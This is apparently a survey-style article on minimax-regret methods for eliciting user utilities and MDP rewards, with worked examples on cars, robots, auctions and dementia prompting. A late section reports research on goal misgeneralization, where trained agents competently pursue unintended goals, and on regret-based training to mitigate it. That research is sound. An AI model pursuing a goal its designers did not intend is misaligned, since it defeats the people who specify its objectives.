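$$MR(x,\mathcal{U}) = \max_{x'} R(x,x',\mathcal{U}), \qquad MMR(\mathcal{U}) = \min_x MR(x,\mathcal{U})$$

A table in the University of Toronto lecture notes makes it easy to compare this rule with others. Its columns are unknown states of the world, but they can equally be four utility functions that the user might have:

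| Option | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The maximin rule picks option 2, which has the best worst case, and the maximax rule picks option 3, which has the highest possible utility. Minimax regret picks option 4, which is never more than 1 below the best option in any column. Option 2 does badly by this measure because it falls 3 below the best option if the user's utility function is u₂. Option 4 isn't the best choice under any of the four functions, so minimax regret recommends an option that no possible user would have chosen.

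When the columns are utility functions, regret has an advantage over maximin. Adding a constant to a utility function changes neither the preferences it represents nor the regret, which is a difference within one column. It can change the maximin choice, though, and adding 10 to every number in the last two columns makes that choice option 1. Multiplication can still change which option has the smallest max regret. Tripling the first column makes it option 1, so the program has to put the possible utility functions on a common scale, as it does when it averages them.

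### Choosing a threshold

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier studied which bound query to ask when the user's answers are the only information. Their program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the utility of each outcome. To compute the pairwise regret of one risky decision against another, it uses the upper bound for every outcome that is more likely under the second decision and the lower bound for the rest.

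A no to a bound query is more informative when the threshold is low, and a yes is more informative when it is high. Wang and Boutilier prove that minimax regret after each answer is piecewise linear in the threshold. As the threshold rises, regret never falls after a no and never rises after a yes, so the program can find the best threshold exactly. For the coffee robot, the two functions meet at the earlier threshold of about 0.96, where minimax regret is zero after either answer.

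With more outcomes, the program needs a rule for weighing each question's two possible answers. One rule chooses the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret the most. It often gets stuck, because every question may have one answer that doesn't reduce regret at all. Wang and Boutilier tested it on a smaller version of the auction from Boutilier's 2002 paper, with three goods and 27 combinations of bids. It stopped after at most five questions, with minimax regret still averaging 0.8 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

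Choosing the question with the highest average improvement across yes and no answers can also get stuck, for a different reason. That question may be at the edge of an outcome's utility range, where the helpful answer can't occur and the other reveals nothing, so the program picks the same question again. The rule that worked weights the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability, assuming every utility within the current bounds is equally likely. Wang and Boutilier prove that under this rule there is always a question worth asking until minimax regret reaches zero.

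In 40 simulated interviews, the probability-weighted rule brought minimax regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. With the simple average, minimax regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions. The actual losses were much smaller than these guarantees. After five questions, the bids recommended with the weighted rule were less than 0.1 below the best, and after 20 they were almost as good as the best.

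The weighted rule uses a prior only to choose questions. If the prior is wrong, the program may need more questions, but the bound on the user's loss still holds. A good prior can help a great deal. In a test with flights from Toronto to San Francisco, the simulated travellers had similar utilities and the program had a rough description of them. It found the best flight within four questions in every run.

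### Finding the safest of billions of products

Wang and Boutilier's program compares every pair of decisions, which is infeasible for the car-rental problem with its 62 billion cars. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) combined regret with generalized additive utility to solve problems of that size.

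Their method is easiest to follow with three cars whose utilities have known bounds:

| Car | Lower bound | Upper bound | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A car's max regret is the highest upper bound among the other cars minus its own lower bound. For A, that is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so A is the safest recommendation.

In the generalized additive model, the bounds apply to table entries for small groups of attributes. The pairwise regret of x against x′ is a sum with one term per group:

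$$R(x,x',\mathcal{U}) = \sum_j r_j(x,x')$$

The term $r_j$ is the upper bound on the rival's entry for group j minus the lower bound on the recommended car's entry. But if both cars have the same entry, $r_j$ is zero, however uncertain that entry is. For instance, colour and doors contribute the same amount to any two red two-door cars.

Finding the safest car is then an optimisation problem:

$$\min_x M \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \ge \sum_j r_j(x,x') \ \text{ for every available car } x'$$

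Boutilier and colleagues write the problem as a mixed integer program, which efficient commercial software can solve. Each table entry gets a yes-or-no variable that records whether the recommended car has that combination of values. Constraints exclude cars that don't exist, such as luxury sedans with four-cylinder engines. The number of variables is manageable, but every rival car adds a constraint on M.

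Constraint generation avoids listing every rival car. It starts with one rival and solves an integer program to find the car with the smallest max regret against it. A second integer program then finds the rival and utility function that give this recommendation the greatest regret. If that regret is larger than the first program's estimate, the method adds the new rival to the list and repeats both steps. Otherwise, the recommendation is optimal.

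Suppose the list starts with only car B. B then seems to have no regret, because its only rival on the list is itself. The second program finds that A could be better by 0.4, so A joins the list. The first program now picks A, with a max regret of 0.3. No rival could be better than A by more than that, so the search ends without adding C to the list.

The savings are enormous in larger problems. With bounds chosen by hand, the car-rental problem needed 63 of its 62 billion constraints and took 15 seconds. A house-buying problem with 20 attributes and about 48 million possible houses needed seven constraints and took half a second. But on randomly generated problems, running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes.

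The procedure can also stop early and still bound minimax regret. The first program gives a lower bound, because its adversary has only a few rivals to choose from. The second gives an upper bound, because the recommended car is already available to the user. After each question, the procedure keeps its list of rivals, since a single answer changes the problem only slightly.

### Two ways to choose questions

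If minimax regret is too high, the program asks a bound query about one table entry and recomputes the regret. Boutilier and colleagues compare several ways to choose the entry. The simplest, "halve the largest gap", is to ask about the entry with the widest interval and use the interval's midpoint as the threshold.

This strategy guarantees that minimax regret is at most ε after $n \log_2(\text{maxspan}/\varepsilon)$ questions, where n is the number of entries and maxspan is Boutilier and colleagues' term for the sum of the widest interval in each group. The product with the highest upper bound on its utility has max regret no greater than the width of its own interval, because no rival can be worth more than that upper bound. That width is at most maxspan, and n questions are enough to halve every interval that matters. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues point out in an earlier version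 of the work, *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, that no strategy does better in the worst case.

But most cases are not the worst case, and in those, halving the largest gap can waste a question. With the three cars above, it means asking about C, whose interval is 0.6 wide. The answer is useless because C is worth at most 0.6 and A is worth at least 0.6.

Under the "current solution" strategy, the program asks only about the recommended product and the rival that could beat it by the most, here A and B. B has the wider interval, so the program asks whether B's utility is above 0.65. If the answer is no, A's max regret falls from 0.3 to 0.05. If the answer is yes, the program switches to B, whose max regret is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15.

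The optimistic-pessimistic strategy is similar but needs less computation, because it picks its two products without computing regret. It takes the product with the highest upper bound and the one with the highest lower bound, and the question is again about the widest interval. For these cars, that gives the same question about B.

The tests used 45 simulated customers for each problem, all of whom answered without error. These are the results for the current-solution strategy, with regret as a share of the best product's utility:

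| Problem | Regret at the start | Regret later |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero after 160 |
| House buying | 40% | under 5% after about 120 questions |

The strategy of halving the largest gap did much worse on the cars, because its questions were about combinations of attributes that no available car has. On problems small enough to compute the average effect of every possible question, the current-solution strategy came close to always choosing the best one.

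Choosing a question about cars took 83 seconds, too long for a conversation. Limiting the computation to five seconds made almost no difference to the results. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy needed a tenth of a second per question and was nearly as good.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be too many for a typical consumer, but consider the number reasonable when the stakes are high. It is roughly one question per table entry, if their figure of 150 entries for this test is right; elsewhere in the paper they give 435 for the car-rental problem. The stronger result is that half as many questions removed most of the regret.

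### A common unit for the answers

These tests treat each table entry as a quantity the user can judge separately, even though entries in overlapping tables have no fixed meaning on their own. Boutilier and colleagues note that their method needs a few extra questions to put the groups on a common scale, unless the entries are amounts of money.

Braziunas and Boutilier built that scale into the regret computation in 2007. In their version, a group's weight and its local values may both be uncertain, and multiplying these unknowns would normally make the problem quadratic. But if each answer about local values concerns only one group, the program can first find the worst local values for each group and then treat them as constants.

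They tested this version on the car-rental problem with 20 simulated customers. Minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when the program asked only about small groups of attributes. The program also had to ask about complete cars to bring regret to zero. Comparisons between two combinations, which are easier to answer than gambles, were very effective for the first ten or so questions.

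Money makes a common scale much easier to find, which suits companies that buy through auctions. Auction software can find the cheapest combination of bids, but a buyer may also care about quality, on-time delivery or how much business goes to one supplier. According to the University of Toronto notes, buyers usually handle this by adding a constraint, rerunning the software and checking the new price, often hundreds of times.

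The regret-based method replaces this search with questions about price. Suppose the cheapest combination gives one supplier 60% of the business, and another combination costs $50,000 more but reduces that share to 40%. The buyer would pay somewhere between $1,000 and $3,500 for each percentage point, so the reduction is worth between $20,000 and $70,000. Choosing the cheapest combination could therefore leave the buyer up to $20,000 worse off than choosing the other, while choosing the other could leave the buyer up to $30,000 worse off. Asking whether the buyer would pay $2,500 per point determines which combination is better.

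Boutilier, Tuomas Sandholm and Rob Shields worked on this problem in 2004. Boutilier and colleagues report from that work that procurement clients objected to recommendations that were good only on average. The clients didn't want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low, and wanted a limit on how much they could leave.

### The objection from irrelevant alternatives

Adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks two others. Suppose the user has one of two utility functions:

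| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Max regret without C | Max regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 11 | – | 8 |

The program recommends A when C is unavailable and B when C is available, although neither the user's possible utilities for A and B nor the evidence about them has changed. Averaging the two utility functions with equal weights gives A 4, B 3 and C 5.5, so A ranks above B whether or not C is available.

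The change happens because, if u₂ is the user's utility function, getting A means missing out on 4 when B is the only alternative and on 11 when C is available too. But it is hard to see why missing out on C should count in favour of B. The effect is also a practical problem, since a seller could steer the program from one existing product to another by adding a new one to the catalogue.

The Toronto notes cite a classic result that no decision rule that avoids probabilities satisfies every principle that seems reasonable. Switching to another such rule would therefore replace this fault with a different one. The alternative is to adopt a prior, and some decision theorists argue that anyone who is uncertain might as well do so.

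Boutilier and colleagues reply that a good prior over utility functions is often hard to obtain and compute with, whereas bounds are easy to obtain from a few questions. Max regret also limits the expected loss under every prior over the feasible set. A program that minimises expected loss does not protect individuals in this way, as the largest losses in the prenatal-testing experiments showed.

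The best argument for minimax regret is that the program can keep asking the user questions. When max regret reaches zero, the recommended option is optimal under every remaining utility function, so the choice of decision rule no longer matters. The objection to minimax regret still applies when the questioning has to stop before then.

The guarantee also depends on the user's answers being right. Suppose car A is really worth 0.6 and car B 0.7, but the user mistakenly says that B is worth less than 0.65. The program recommends A and calculates a loss of at most 0.05, when the actual loss is 0.1. The mistake removes the user's true utility function from the feasible set, and later answers can't restore it. A Bayesian program that allows for errors would only lower that function's probability.

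### The best options to show and the best question to ask

Online shops usually show several products at once. The customer may buy one of them, or may click on one and keep looking, which gives the program information about their preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that the program can show a set of products that the customer is likely to want and that also makes an informative comparison.

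Suppose two kinds of customer are equally likely:

| Car | First customer | Second customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sports car | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Blue sports car | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Van | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The sports cars have the highest averages, but showing both is a poor recommendation. The first customer would take the red one and the second the blue one, for an average utility of (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Showing the red sports car and the van gives (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. In general, the value of a set S as a recommendation is the expected utility of the customer's favourite in it:

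$$EUS(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x\in S} u(x)\right]$$

The pair of sports cars is a much better question, because the answer tells the program which customer it is serving. The program can then recommend the red sports car to the first customer and the van to the second, for an average of 0.9. But it could have achieved the same average by showing the red sports car and the van at the start.

The general proof uses the same step. For any question, the options that the program would recommend after each possible answer form a new set. If the program shows this set immediately, the customer can pick the option they would have received after answering, or a better one. Showing the new set is therefore worth at least as much as asking the original question. Conversely, asking about a set is worth at least as much as showing it, because the program can always recommend the option the customer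 picked. So no question of the same size is worth more than asking about the best set to show.

This also saves computation. A program that values a question directly has to find the best recommendation after every answer, but valuing a set as a recommendation only requires averaging the utility of the customer's favourite option in it. Each added option helps less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. A program can therefore build the set one option at a time, adding the one that helps most at each step. A standard theorem guarantees that this achieves at least 63% of the highest possible value if utilities are never negative.

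The equivalence applies to the value of a single question followed by a recommendation. The best question may be different if the program can ask several, as Boutilier's seven-outcome example showed.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove a matching result for regret. The max regret of a set is the most that the best available option could exceed the user's favourite in the set:

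$$SMR(S,\mathcal{U}) = \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\left[\max_{y} u(y) - \max_{x\in S} u(x)\right]$$

The set that minimises this is also the question that leaves the least minimax regret after the worst possible answer. It may not contain the best single recommendation. In the Toronto table of four options, option 4 is the safest choice if the program can show only one. If it can show three, the set of options 1, 2 and 3 has a max regret of zero, because under each utility function one of them is best. Every set of three that includes option 4 has a max regret of 1.

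## Eliciting rewards for sequential decisions, from 2009

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), first presented in 2009, Kevin Regan and Boutilier extend minimax regret from single decisions, such as buying a car, to sequential ones, such as those of an office robot whose reward function guides every choice it makes. They give three reasons why people find rewards hard to specify.

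One difficulty is that rewards measure strength of preference. A user may know that late coffee is worse than late mail without knowing whether it is one and a half times or twice as bad. Another is the number of rewards, since an office with 400 states and ten actions has 4,000 state-action pairs, each of which can have its own reward. The last is that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. If a designer asks how good it is for the robot to be in the mailroom, the user may give a high number because the robot has to go there to collect the mail. The program would then add that number to the reward for delivery, and the robot might earn more by staying in the mailroom than by delivering anything.

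Regan and Boutilier therefore look for a good policy without requiring the exact rewards. Their program has the transition probabilities but only a feasible set of reward functions, typically defined by a lower and an upper bound on each reward. In later papers they call this model an imprecise-reward MDP.

### Visitation frequencies

To compare policies under many reward functions at once, the program describes each policy by its visitation frequencies. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The policy's value is

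$$V = \sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway with γ = 0.9. It can go to the kitchen and make coffee at every later step, for a reward of c each time, or go to the mailroom and sort mail at every later step, for m each time. If it goes to the kitchen, its frequency there is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the policy is worth 9c. Going to the mailroom is likewise worth 9m. The frequencies depend only on how the robot moves, so the program can compute them without c or m. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of rewards, just as a lottery's expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities.

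A set of non-negative numbers f is a possible set of frequencies if, for every state s′,

$$\sum_a f(s',a) = \beta(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P gives the transition probabilities. In words, the visits to a state are the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. The kitchen's 9 visits are 0.9 times the sum of one departure from the hallway and nine steps spent in the kitchen. These conditions are linear, so a program can search over frequencies instead of policies. To recover the policy, it divides each action's frequency in a state by the total for that state.

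### Finding the safest policy

The computation uses constraint generation, as in the search for the safest car. The master problem finds the frequencies with the smallest max regret against a list of pairs, each with a reward function and a rival policy. The subproblem then searches for a feasible pair against which the resulting policy has greater regret, and this pair is added to the list.

Let c be between 0.4 and 1, and m between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the list starts with the mailroom policy and the rewards that favour it most, c = 0.4 and m = 0.7. The solution to the master problem is then to go to the mailroom, with an apparent regret of zero. Solving the subproblem shows that with c = 1 and m = 0.5 the kitchen is better by 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. With both pairs on the list, the solution to the master problem is to go to the kitchen with probability 0.625, which limits the loss to about 1.69.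 Solving the subproblem again reveals no larger loss, so the search ends. This randomised policy is the safest; always going to the kitchen would risk a loss of 2.7.

The master problem is a linear program and easy to solve. The subproblem is much harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the rival's frequencies and the rewards. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed integer program. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret for uncertain rewards is NP-hard.

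An ordinary MDP doesn't need this machinery because dynamic programming can solve it. Dynamic programming finds the best last action in each state, uses the results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. It fails here because the same unknown reward function applies to the whole history. Suppose the robot runs one errand in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the user values either coffee or mail at 1 and the other at 0. Coffee in the morning and mail in the afternoon earns 1 in either case, which is 1 less than the best plan. Coffee both times could earn 2 less. But for the afternoon alone, the two errands have the same max regret, so working backwards gives no reason to choose mail. Adding up the worst case for each errand also fails. It gives coffee followed by mail a regret of 2 instead of 1, because it combines a morning when the user wants mail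 with an afternoon when the user wants coffee.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, shows a related failure of the maximin rule. When rewards are uncertain, the policy with the best worst case can depend on the starting state, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state.

### How much the program has to learn

To reduce regret, the program asks bound queries such as "Is the reward for making coffee at least 0.7?" It adapts the current-solution strategy by multiplying the width of each reward's interval by how often the current policy earns that reward, then asking about the reward with the largest product. In the example, coffee's interval is 0.6 wide and its frequency is 5.6, and mail's figures are 0.2 and 3.4, so the program asks about coffee. If the answer is yes, c is at least 0.7 and m is at most 0.7,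 so going to the kitchen is certainly optimal and the program can stop, even though neither reward is known exactly. If the answer is no, minimax regret falls from 1.69 to 1.08 and the program asks again.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the 2009 experiments. In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the current-solution strategy brought regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward. At that point 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The strategy of halving the largest gap left only 15.6%, so many of its questions gathered information that the decision didn't require.

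That knowledge may still be useful later. If the hallway robot becomes able to tidy the laboratory for a known reward of 0.8 per step, knowing that the reward for coffee is between 0.7 and 1 is no longer enough to determine the best job. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rejects the usual form of minimax regret for this reason. It aims to combine the utilities of several stakeholders and reuse them as the available policies change. A regret bound for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another, but a close estimate of each person's utilities does. Asking only what the current decision requires therefore saves the most effort when the decision won't change much.

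The second test in 2009 came from autonomic computing, in which software takes over the work of system administrators. A manager program moves servers between applications as demand changes, and the reward for each allocation depends on how much the applications gain from it. Calculating that gain can take a lot of computation, so each query uses computer time rather than a person's time. The problem had 900 state-action pairs. The regret-based program queried 106.5 of them on average, or 12%, while a version based on maximin queried 68%. This is probably because maximin measures only how badly the current policy could do, while regret also measures how much a better policy could gain, which helps identify the most useful queries.

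Both tests used small problems and simulated users who never made a mistake. Real people would be prone to a confusion that Regan and Boutilier describe. If they answer a bound query about immediate reward with long-term value in mind, they may rule out their true reward function.

### Policies that could be optimal

The subproblem was the main bottleneck in the computation. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) made it easier by computing in advance all nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal for at least one reward function in the feasible set. In the hallway example, going to the kitchen and going to the mailroom are both nondominated. Tidying the laboratory for a known reward of 0.45 is dominated, because sorting mail is always worth at least 0.5.

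The rival that causes the most regret must be nondominated, because for any given reward function the worst rival is the optimal policy. Given a complete list of nondominated policies, the algorithm can solve a small linear program for each one to find the rewards that maximise its advantage over the current policy. On random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed integer program.

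To build the list, Regan and Boutilier adapted Witness, an algorithm for partially observable MDPs. The two problems are similar because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, just as it is linear in the belief state's probabilities in a partially observable MDP. The algorithm starts with an optimal policy for an arbitrary feasible reward function. It then considers deviations in which the agent takes one different action in one state and afterwards follows the old policy. If some reward function makes a deviation better than every policy on the list, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that an incomplete list always has such a deviation, so the list is complete when the search finds none.

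The length of the list depends mainly on how many unknown numbers the reward function contains. When the reward was a sum of two terms, each covering one yes-or-no feature, the average number of nondominated policies grew only from about 3 with 4 states to 11 with 64 states. With the number of states fixed at 64, adding features had a far larger effect:

| Features in the reward | Unknown rewards | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
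|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

These are averages over 20 random problems. Writing the reward as a sum of small terms therefore reduces the computation as well as the number of questions. If every state-action pair has its own reward, even a problem with a few states can have more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

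A partial list is often good enough. If, for every feasible reward function, the list contains a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum, then the recommended policy's max regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. In problems with 256 states and six unknown rewards, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding those 500 took under two hours on average, but the program can do that before it interacts with the user. Each regret computation then took less than half a second.

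### Prompting people with dementia

A short list of policies chosen before the interview may lack those that matter late in it. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier solved this by changing the list as the answers come in. Each answer shrinks the feasible set and makes some listed policies dominated, so the program replaces them with new ones.

It also has a better way to choose which policies to add. For each policy on the list, the program finds the region of reward functions where that policy beats the rest of the list. The list's shortfall from the true optimum is greatest at a corner of one of these regions, so the program checks only the corners and adds the optimal policy for the one with the largest shortfall. Checking the corners also shows how large the remaining error can be, which the 2010 algorithm couldn't do.

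The test used a variant of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as handwashing. At each moment it can wait, give one of five prompts of increasing intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. It tracks how many steps the person has completed, how long the current step has taken, and which prompts have failed. A more intrusive prompt is more likely to get the person to the next step, but its chance of success falls once a prompt has failed or a long delay has passed.

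The reward has four parts: a large reward for finishing the task, a small one for each completed step, a small penalty for delay, and a penalty for each prompt, reflecting the person's loss of independence. Suppose the penalty for a prompt is 3 and the prompt raises the chance of immediate progress from 50% to 80%. The system should give the prompt only if immediate progress is worth more than 10 compared with further delay. A caregiver who values immediate progress at 8 would want the system to wait, while one who values it at 12 would want it to speak. The system cannot settle this disagreement from what it observes, because the disagreement is about how much independence matters.

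With 14 steps, the problem had 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown rewards. The program could hold fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies if it was to compute regret within a second. It had ten seconds to revise the list while it waited for each answer. The results compare a fixed list with a revised one, where regret means the guaranteed upper bound as a share of its starting level:

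| | Fixed list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to bring regret down to 20% | almost 35 | about 12 |
| Final result | stuck at about 18% after 40 questions | optimal policy after about 60 questions |

A caregiver could plausibly answer sixty questions, about five per unknown reward, in one sitting, but no caregiver took part in the test. Regan and Boutilier set the initial bounds much as they did for random problems, by drawing a true value for each reward and placing an interval of random width around it. The test therefore shows that the computation is fast enough for an interview, but not whether caregivers can judge "the reward for a delay of three" at all. It is also unclear whose preferences should count, since the caregiver answers the questions but the person washing their hands hears the prompts.

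In a companion paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed questions for rewards that are sums of separate terms, like COACH's. They again tested the questions on autonomic computing and assistive technology. As with cars, the program can ask about one term at a time, such as how much worse one prompt is than another.

### Asking while planning

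Regan and Boutilier's program computes a complete policy before each question. Later methods ask questions during planning. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) presents one that starts with only a ranking of the rewards. When planning requires a comparison that the ranking doesn't settle, such as one coffee followed by nothing against two letters in a row, the method asks a human tutor which sequence is better. Each answer gives a linear constraint on the rewards, so the feasible set keeps the simple shape that the regret methods rely on.

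Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* applied the idea to decision trees in 2017. The unknown is the utility of the final outcomes, such as amounts of profit, and there are no rewards along the way. The program works backwards from the end of the tree. At each decision it asks bound queries until minimax regret for that decision is at most δ/η, where η is the largest number of decisions on any path through the tree. It then keeps one option and moves on. The losses along a path add up to at most δ, so the final plan is within δ of the best.

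This avoids the failure of dynamic programming, but the user has to answer questions. In the errand example, coffee and mail tied in the afternoon because the program had no information about which one the user wanted. Benabbou and Perny's program would ask the user before working back to earlier decisions.

Their largest trees had nine decisions on each path and 2⁵¹¹ possible policies. With δ = 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the program needed 23 questions and 65 seconds on average. They compared it with a program that lists every possibly optimal policy before asking any questions. On trees with six decisions per path and δ = 0.05, that program took 35 minutes and asked 12 questions, while theirs took about a second and asked 22. Asking early saves computation but wastes some questions on parts of the tree that turn out not to matter. The low question counts also depend on an assumption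 that utility rises smoothly with the outcome, which lets a few weights describe the whole function. As in the earlier work, the users were simulated.

### Training agents by regret

Since 2020, researchers have also used minimax regret to train agents. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced the method, which they called "unsupervised environment design". An adversary chooses the training situations in which the agent does worst compared with an optimal policy, and the agent learns from those.

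*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this criterion to agents that learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. For example, a mouse that almost always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner, and the error becomes visible only when the cheese is somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) had already demonstrated the problem.

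Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000, and reaching it is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, which ordinary training may not detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if mazes that expose the difference between the goals are no more frequent than the error that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal in training and then fail when those mazes become common.

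Max regret is a policy's regret in its worst maze, not its average over mazes, so it is high if the mouse ignores the cheese in even one. They prove that any policy within ε of minimax regret is also within ε of optimal under every possible mix of the mazes. The proof relies on the agent seeing which maze it is in, which allows one policy to be optimal in all of them and makes minimax regret zero. Regan and Boutilier's robot can't see which reward function is true, so it has to choose a policy that limits its regret across the possible ones until someone answers a question.

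The experiments used three grid worlds. In two of them, agents given ordinary training on random mazes learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were revealing, and the third required about 1%. In the world with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit mazes and had access to the best achievable return in each, produced agents that learned the right goal in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

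But that adversary used information that is rarely available. A practical adversary estimates regret by comparing the agent's current return with its best past return in the same maze. In a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the agent seldom achieved a high return in the revealing mazes, so the adversary underestimated its regret there. One of the regret-based methods then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need revealing mazes, either in the training distribution or created by the adversary's edits.

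This work treats only the environment as uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal, even in the rare situations where that goal differs from the wrong one. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those situations and suggest treating the goal as uncertain there, which would bring back the 2009 problem of uncertain rewards. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses regret with known rewards. Its method prepares several policies for different possible transition probabilities, and the agent selects among them as it acts.

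*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a finite list of MDPs that may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The guarantee doesn't extend to a user whose preferences are missing from the list, so someone still has to include the right reward function.

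## Which questions people can answer, from 2009

Most of the simulated users in these experiments answered questions without error from an exact utility function. Real people may not have such a function, and even those who do may answer differently when a question is reworded.

### Choices that no utility function fits

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known difficulty in 1953. Gilbert, Benabbou and colleagues (2017), in *Incremental Decision Making Under Risk with the Weighted Expected Utility Model*, use a simpler version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It consists of two choices:

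| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Choice 2 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

Most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment, the majorities were 80% and 65%.

Suppose receiving nothing has utility 0, $4,000 has utility 1, and $3,000 has an unknown utility v. The first preference requires v > 0.8. The second requires 0.2 > 0.25v, which means v < 0.8, so no value of v fits both. Each option in the second choice gives a 25% chance of receiving the corresponding option in the first and a 75% chance of nothing. Someone who satisfies the substitutability axiom must therefore choose the same way both times.

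In elicitation, the first choice is a bound query, so when the person takes the certain $3,000, the program infers that v is at least 0.8. It then recommends a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000, though most people prefer the opposite. Asking more bound queries wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one compares a certain outcome with a gamble.

### Answers that depend on the question

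In his elicitation lecture, Boutilier describes three other effects. The first is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, participants wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then bid for wine and chocolate in a mock auction. According to the lecture, those whose digits were above 50 bid 60% to 120% more than the others. The threshold in a bound query could have a similar influence, because the user reads it just before making a judgement. But the evidence for anchoring is mixed. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

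People's choices can depend on how the same options are worded, an effect called framing. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a programme against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain option. Other participants saw the same two programmes described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% preferred the gamble. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 36 samples of participants and found the effect at roughly half its original size. An analyst who asks about "an 80% chance of the best car" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks about "a 20% risk of the worst".

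The third is the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to half the participants in a 1990 experiment. Boutilier gives the owners' median asking price as $5.79 and the other participants' median offer as $2.25. When the owners had tokens with a fixed cash value instead of mugs, the gap disappeared. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler showed in 2005 that it could also disappear for mugs if participants first had training and paid practice. The effect complicates Boutilier's suggestion to use the customer's present car as the reference in questions about weights, because a customer may dislike giving up a feature of that car more than they would have valued gaining it.

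### Models that allow for these choices

One way to explain the Allais choices is to suppose that people don't take probabilities at face value. In rank-dependent utility, a weighting function φ transforms the probability of getting at least a given outcome:

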